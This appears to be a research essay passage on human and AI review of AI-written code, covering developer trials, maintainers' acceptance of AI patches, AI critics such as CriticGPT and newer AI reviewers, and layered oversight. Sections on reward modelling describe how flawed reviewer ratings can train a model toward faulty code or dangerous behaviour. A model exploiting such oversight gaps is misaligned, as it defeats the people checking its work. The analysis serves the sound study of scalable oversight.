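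The trial didn't measure how much of the rejected output was sound, but most of the indirect evidence supports the developers' judgment. They described edits in the wrong place, unrelated changes that they had to find and remove, and code that didn't follow the project's conventions. One developer explained that the model had not accounted for an unusual case in which a particular line was needed for compatibility with older versions. The developers also had reason to want the AI to succeed, since they thought it was saving them time.

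Some of the clean-up may still have reflected under-reliance. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that agents could often implement the core function correctly on several of these projects but left out documentation, tests or required formatting. Whether a developer should fix such code or discard it depends on how long the missing work would take. One developer, though, spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing everything away, which suggests that the developer gave up too late.

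Excessive checking also can't explain the whole slowdown. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and developers spent about 11 of those minutes (9%) reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. Even if all of that work had been unnecessary, skipping it would have saved only a little over half of the extra 19 minutes.

The developers therefore put too much trust in the tool to save them time, yet rejected most of what it wrote. In a survey, they could have reported either high or low trust in AI, depending on the question's wording.

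The slowdown did not recur in a larger trial of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, which METR began in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for that reason. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part. The follow-up doesn't report the share of AI output that developers accepted, so it doesn't show whether they had become less demanding. However, experts who refuse to work without AI evidently trust it in some respects.

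### When maintainers do not know who wrote the code

Another METR study comes closer to measuring false alarms among experts. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written patches. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches in runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real problems from open-source projects and grades solutions by running tests.

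METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. The maintainers may have guessed in some cases, because AI code can have a recognisable style and the human patches were already part of the projects.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of those human patches, all of which the projects had merged before the study. They accepted 68% and asked for changes to the rest, about 15 patches.

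That 32% is a rough baseline for false alarms. It is higher than the sceptic's 20% in the worked example, even though the maintainers didn't know where the patches came from. If a study found that experts objected to a third of sound AI patches, that alone would not show that they distrusted AI, because these maintainers objected to about the same share of human patches.

The baseline is imprecise because, with only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Some of the objections may also have been right, since an earlier merge does not prove that a patch was sound, and a project's standards can change. The maintainers didn't have their usual automated checks, which may have made them more cautious. Many of their objections were probably minor, since on average they judged the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable.

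The maintainers accepted between about a third and a half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests, below the baseline of 68%. METR adjusted for the baseline by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the test-passing patches would still not have been merged.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The first two are serious faults in code that had passed its tests. A reviewer who trusted the tests would have missed them, so this is evidence for careful checking. Objections to quality are harder to judge because experts disagree about style and no test can resolve those disagreements.

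METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to feedback and try again. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so today's agents may do considerably better.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers raise false alarms about AI and human patches equally often. If they guessed that a patch came from an AI and judged it more strictly, some of the remaining gap reflects distrust. If they recognised human patches that their projects had already merged, the 68% is too high, and experts raise even more false alarms about unfamiliar code.

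METR's method could test the fifth link of the claim directly if maintainers saw some of the human patches labeled as AI-written and others labeled as human-written. Any difference in rejections would then be due to the label. The study would need to be much larger, because an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rejection rate from 32% to 45% would require about 220 reviews under each label.

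## What this means for human oversight at scale

AI agents already write more code than people review, and even an expert can struggle to judge some of it. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check unaided. In many proposed methods, one AI model helps a person judge another model's work, for example by pointing out possible errors in its code.

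Teams use human reviews of code to decide which changes to merge, and companies that develop AI models can also use them for training, by rewarding a model for code that people approve. A reviewer who overlooks a missing permission check before a merge lets one faulty change into one program. If the people who rate code for training keep overlooking missing permission checks, training will do little to make the model include these checks in any code it writes.

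### How uneven checking affects training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate samples of a model's output, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings. Further training then adjusts the first model to produce output that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose the reviewers in the earlier worked example supplied the ratings, with a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for an objection. The narrow sceptic approves 80% of sound code, 20% of code with logic faults and 60% of code with other faults:

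| | Neutral reviewer | Narrow sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for sound code | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average reward for code with a logic fault | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average reward for code with another fault | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain from removing a logic fault | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Gain from removing another fault | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The narrow sceptic and the neutral reviewer catch the same share of faults overall, but the sceptic's ratings discourage logic faults three times as strongly as other faults, while the neutral reviewer's ratings discourage both equally.

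The sceptic's ratings still favour sound code over faulty code of either kind. But they can encourage a model to produce more faulty code when it has to trade one kind of fault for another. Suppose a new habit, such as writing shorter programs, removes the logic fault from 10 changes in every 100 but leaves a necessary part out of 20 others that used to be sound. The number of faulty changes rises by 10, yet the narrow sceptic approves two more changes (10 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.2 = 2), so training on the sceptic's ratings would encourage the habit. The neutral reviewer would approve five fewer changes, so training on that reviewer's ratings would discourage it.

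False alarms can mislead a model too. If reviewers object to sound code whenever it uses an unfamiliar technique, the model learns to avoid the technique.

People who rate output for training miss faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used an AI critic to look for problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When the critic flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critic's comments, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without such comments, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

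This shows errors in the ratings, but not what a model learned from them. McAleese and colleagues warn that systematic flaws in human evaluation could lead to dangerous behaviour if training optimises strongly against them. They considered it too expensive to train models with and without the critic's help and compare the results.

When a developer also rewards a model for passing tests, human approval matters most for qualities that tests measure poorly, such as design and maintainability. Practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey ranked these qualities lower when reviewing AI-authored changes.

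### Twice the code and slower reading

As an illustration, suppose agents double the number of changes a team has to review, and each change takes a third longer to read, roughly the increase that an AI label produced in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study. The team would then need 2 × 4/3, or about 2.7, times as many review hours. *Support, Not Automation* (Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) cites estimates that developers spend 10% to 20% of their working time on code review. That share would rise to between 27% and 53%, which would be hard for most teams to sustain.

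If the hours stay fixed, reviewers can give this much attention to only three changes in eight. Scrutiny can therefore be selective in which changes people review, as well as in what they check within each one. A sceptical reviewer who spends an extra hour on one agent's pull request may leave the next one unread and miss every kind of fault in it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as output doubled.

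Other figures suggest the illustration is not extreme. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects in which the lines of code added rose by 281% in the first month after adopting the Cursor agent, though the gain faded after two months. It also cites records from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. That figure may include time spent waiting for a reviewer.

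### Sending experts to the riskiest changes

A team that cannot read everything closely can try to spend its experts' time where faults are most likely. Reviewers may find this hard unaided. According to *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), AI tools present every part of a change with the same confidence, which gives reviewers no way to divide their attention by risk.

Meta uses a language model to estimate how likely each code change is to cause an incident after release. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials at the company. The first covered 15,794 changes with risk scores in the top 5%. Half went through the usual review. For the other half, Meta's software assigned an extra reviewer and showed a warning if the author tried to merge the change without resolving the risk. Authors could dismiss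 the warning by giving a reason.

The extra steps increased the number of comments by 6% and long comments by 9%. Authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 10% more changes ended with a risk score below the threshold. The time from publishing a change to merging it rose by only 0.45%.

These results are encouraging for a simple intervention, but none of them is a count of faults. The same risk score was used to trigger the warning and to measure success, and an author who brought it below the threshold no longer needed the extra approval. Some authors may therefore have lowered the score without making their code safer. Some of the abandoned changes may also have been sound. Reviewers' active reading time rose by only 1%, although the software had assigned an additional reviewer, so the extra reviewers cannot have added much close reading.

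The second trial, with 5,372 changes, tested a new method of choosing the extra reviewer, which favoured people who had recently worked on the same files or with the same author. The people it recommended wrote 10% more comments and accepted 8% more changes, and total reading time rose by 11%. The share of changes that ended below the risk threshold did not change significantly.

A smaller experiment did count defects. Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, built a tool called Gherald that shows reviewers how experienced a change's author is and how often the affected files have had bugs. The analysis covered 48 people, who each reviewed three changes to a Java library. Those with Gherald found 30% of the known defects on average, compared with 12% for those without it (p = 0.03 on a one-sided test). Of the 26 people with the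 tool, 13 found at least one defect, compared with 5 of the 22 without it.

Yu and colleagues chose changes for which Gherald's risk ratings were correct, so the result shows how much a correct warning can help. Real warnings are often wrong or absent. Before building Gherald, they tried JITLine, an established program that predicts which changes will introduce defects. It flagged 17% of the changes that later proved defective in one project and 12% in another. A team that sent only the flagged changes to its experts would have given most of the defective changes a lighter review.

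Gherald would also need changes before it could handle agents' code. Three of its measures describe the author's experience, recent activity and familiarity with the files. An agent that works on every file every day would look like an expert by all three measures.

### Dividing the search

Even the right expert, reviewing the right change, may check it narrowly. A checklist that reminds reviewers to look for missing parts and duplication as well as logic errors may not solve this. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, a checklist brought no significant gain once reviewers knew to look for security problems.

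Separate passes may therefore work better than a longer list. A reviewer could read the change once for logic, then look for the code that meets each requirement, and finally search the project for existing functions that do the same job. The last two passes start outside the diff, where the evidence of missing parts and duplication is. If each pass took half as long as an ordinary review, all three would take 50% longer than one review, so a team would probably have to keep them for risky changes or divide them among several people.

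Tests can take over part of the search for errors, as long as the code's author doesn't write them. A person or a different model that writes tests from the requirement, without seeing the code, cannot copy the agent's misreading of the requirement, though ambiguous wording might mislead both.

Shen and colleagues report evidence that ordinary tests miss faulty code. Other researchers had written stronger tests, called SWE-ABS, for the problems in SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected 18.6% of the patches that had passed the original ones (2,682 of 14,446 patches from 39 agents).

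That figure makes independent tests look better than they are, for two reasons. The researchers derived the stronger tests from each project's official fix, which a team does not have when it reviews a new change. The tests also reject some correct patches. Some tests required details of the official fix that the original problem never mentioned, and the SWE-ABS researchers had to repair such tests for 53 of the 500 problems. When Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 patches that the repaired tests had rejected, they judged 8 to be correct.

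### Showing the prompt and explaining the verdict

Reviewers of AI-written code often have no statement of what the code is for. Attaching the prompt would provide one with little effort. Some participants in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study checked the code against the prompt as they would against a requirement, and this kind of check should help reviewers notice when parts of the code are missing. Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may also help, as it apparently did in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

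A prompt contains only what its writer thought to ask for. If the writer forgot about permissions, a reviewer who checks the code only against the prompt won't catch the omission. Reviewers should therefore see the original request from the customer or project as well as the prompt.

Explanations from an AI are harder to assess, because a persuasive explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people, about half of them working developers, to accept or reject nine small Python pull requests. An AI reviewer, based on the older GPT-4o model, recommended a decision on each. Participants sometimes saw only the recommendation, sometimes a list of reasons as well, and sometimes both of these plus detailed explanations attached to particular pieces of code:

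| | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI reviewer (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that followed the recommendation | 67% | 89% | 77% |
| Average time per pull request | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

Every recommendation matched the real project's decision, so by that standard participants were wrong whenever they overruled one. They did so a third of the time when the recommendation came without reasons. Adding a short list of reasons removed most of this under-reliance.

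Participants trusted the detailed explanations most, but they apparently agreed with the AI less after reading them than after reading the short list. The difference in agreement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a programming error had paired some pull requests with some conditions more often than others. Gao and colleagues suggest that the detailed explanations gave people more to question. One participant sensibly overruled the AI because its argument seemed to contradict its conclusion, although the conclusion was correct.

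Because the AI was never wrong, we cannot tell from the experiment whether reviewers used good judgment or simply followed the AI. The short list might have raised agreement with bad advice just as much. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with some faulty recommendations, as Gao and colleagues propose.

### Testing reviewers with known faults

Code reviewers seldom learn what they missed, so they have little chance to correct their blind spots. A team could change this by planting faults in the review queue, telling each reviewer afterwards which ones they caught, and removing the faults before merging the code.

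Judging by the visual-search experiments described earlier, short bursts of frequent seeded faults would work better than the occasional fault at regular intervals, but would also cause more false alarms. Seeding one fault a month might mostly teach reviewers that code is usually fine.

Seeding faults would be useful even if it didn't improve anyone's reviewing, because it measures how many faults reviewers miss, which a revert rate does not. With about 25 seeded faults of each kind, a team could usually detect a gap in miss rates between logic faults and other faults as wide as the narrow sceptic's. If the team added changes known to be sound, with and without an AI label, it could also measure false alarms.

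Realistic faults are hard to make. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They still found these bugs quite different from the errors that models make naturally. Feedback on unrealistic faults could give reviewers new wrong expectations.

### CriticGPT and the cost of invented bugs

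The critic in that project, CriticGPT, was an early AI code reviewer that OpenAI built from GPT-4 in 2024. The contractors who had inserted bugs then rated several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell whether a critique mentioned them. OpenAI trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to train the critic.

To test the critic, McAleese and colleagues compared its reviews with those of contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's output. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Other contractors then judged the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

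CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, the judges preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' lower score mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to their unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries and to the difficulty of some bugs.

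Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote much more comprehensive reviews than those working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and reported fewer that didn't exist. So they mostly helped by removing false alarms. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. Similarly, the 29 professionals in Tufano and colleagues' experiment rarely found faults that ChatGPT's review had missed.

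CriticGPT also had an adjustable criterion. The software generated many critiques and chose the one with the highest score, which combined the reward model's rating with a bonus for each problem listed. A larger bonus produced longer critiques with more real bugs and more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting would be best for training. For deciding whether to merge code, the best setting would depend on how much harm a missed fault would do compared with the time lost investigating an imaginary one.

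The test used short pieces of code with no other files to consult, so it could not measure duplication or poor integration. The models are also now far out of date.

### What current AI reviewers catch

Shen and colleagues tested three of Anthropic's current models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, in November 2026. Each model reviewed 90 patches that other AI agents had written for Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong and 35 were correct according to the stronger SWE-ABS tests and the researchers' own checks.

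The reviewers could read the whole project, run commands and write their own tests, but could not see the official fix or use the internet. Each model reviewed every patch three times, at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. The counts also allow a rough estimate of sensitivity:

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Approximate d' | Average cost per review |
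|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 1.1 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | 1.7 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 | 2 | 1.2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | 1.4 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | 0.8 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 1.2 | $0.008 |

With greater effort, the models caught more wrong patches and raised few or no extra false alarms, much like the sceptic in the worked example who checks everything better. But even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues estimate that one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong. If that were the rate before review, about one in eleven of the patches that Opus accepted at medium or high effort would still be wrong.

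The models may have done better than this suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. For six patches, the report clearly requires it, and Opus at high effort accepted only one of those. But Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, judged what the reports required, and six patches are too few for a reliable rate.

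Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. A person who reads only the verdict would miss this information. Reading the comments on accepted patches might recover it, but the analysis did not include a count of the concerns the models raised about correct patches. If they raised as many, reading the comments would take more effort than it was worth.

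Opus may also have been biased. It could often reproduce a project's official fix from the problem report alone, presumably because it had seen the fix in training. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of wrong patches on problems where it could reproduce the whole fix, and 27% where it could reproduce only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may approve a patch because it resembles the memorized fix. If so, an expectation narrowed the review, as in selective scrutiny, but without any distrust. Another possible explanation is that the problems with memorized fixes were harder to review.

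No humans reviewed the 90 patches, so the study can't show whether people would have done better. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, a company whose software uses an AI reviewer in this way, but the results are not favorable to the product. Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting makes AI review a strong gate and that it should complement tests.

### Why different misses matter

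An AI reviewer adds most when it catches what the human misses. Suppose the narrow sceptic, who finds 16 of 20 logic faults and 8 of 20 others, works with an AI reviewer that also finds 24 of the 40, and their misses within each kind of fault are independent. If the AI has the same strengths as the sceptic, about 8 faults get past both. If it has the opposite strengths, finding 8 logic faults and 16 others, fewer than 5 do. Either AI reviewer would have the same overall score when tested alone.

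Misses on the same kind of fault may not be independent either. In the Django study, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their catches had been unrelated, the two models together would have caught about 42. They caught 34, because both caught the same 22. The patch explained far more of the variation in catches than the model and effort level did, so adding another model from the same family brings limited benefit.

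People and AI reviewers may overlap less. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human reviewers' comments on 179 real pull requests with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT made the same suggestion as the human reviewers only 10% of the time. It also raised many issues that they had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful. An AI reviewer like this would add many useful comments, but people would have to read and discard more than half of the extra ones. The study covered only code quality improvements, so it does not show whether people and AI miss different bugs.

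Combining reviewers also produces more false alarms. If the sceptic and the AI each independently flag 20% of sound changes, a team that investigates every objection will investigate 36% of its sound changes. Acting on the objections can also do harm. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements. Its method counts both the programs a review repairs and those it breaks.

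The burden is smaller when an objection is quick to check. In the Django study, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a demonstration, such as an input and the result it produced. Teams could ask sceptical human reviewers for the same, because "this fails when the list is empty" takes a minute to confirm, while "I don't trust this function" may take an hour to answer. A demonstration cannot settle every dispute, though. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 pointed to a real defect that the project's official fix also contained, so the disagreement was about whether the defect mattered.

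### Layers of review

Most proposals for AI-assisted review keep a person in the process. Heander and colleagues propose that AI agents gather the reasons for a change, summarise it and mark possible defects, while human reviewers make the decision. They argue that full automation would lose other benefits of review, such as spreading knowledge of the code and sharing responsibility for it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes a layered process in which an AI reviews first and the code's author responds until the AI has no more suggestions. A designated person then decides whether the change is critical or complex enough to need a human review.

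Nobody had tested either design when the papers appeared. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that presented an AI review at the start and one that answered reviewers' questions. Developers generally preferred to start with the AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which tool helped them find more faults.

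Layers of oversight work best when they miss different faults. If three layers each catch 60% of faults independently, 6% get through. Suppose instead that a fifth of the faults come from a misunderstanding all three layers share, so none can catch them, while each layer still catches 60% of all faults. Then 21% get through, and a fourth or fifth layer that shares the misunderstanding would hardly help.

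Agents make it more likely that code and its review will share the same misunderstanding. *From Peer Review to Self-Review* describes how the first detailed human review is moving to the developer who directed the agent. That developer knows what the code was meant to do, which an outsider often does not. But if the developer's instructions were wrong, the agent's code, its tests and this first review may all contain the same mistake. A second reviewer who starts from the original request has a better chance of noticing it.

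The order of the layers matters too. People who begin with an AI's comments tend to stick to the points it raised. They could instead record their own findings first, then read the AI's review and look into the differences. This would keep the two reviews independent, but it would forgo any time saved by reading the AI's review early. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that each layer should pass on the evidence that the next one needs. An AI reviewer would therefore report which tests it ran and what it did not examine, as well as its verdict.

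In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues instead that coding agents are now capable enough to make traditional human review unnecessary. This may already be true for some changes, since a hurried human review of a routine change may catch little that tests and a capable AI reviewer miss. The Django results are a reason for caution where errors have serious consequences. A team could test whether its own code still needs human review by sending the same seeded faults through AI review alone and through AI and human review together. If the human reviewers caught almost nothing extra in routine changes, they could spend that time on the changes where they caught more.
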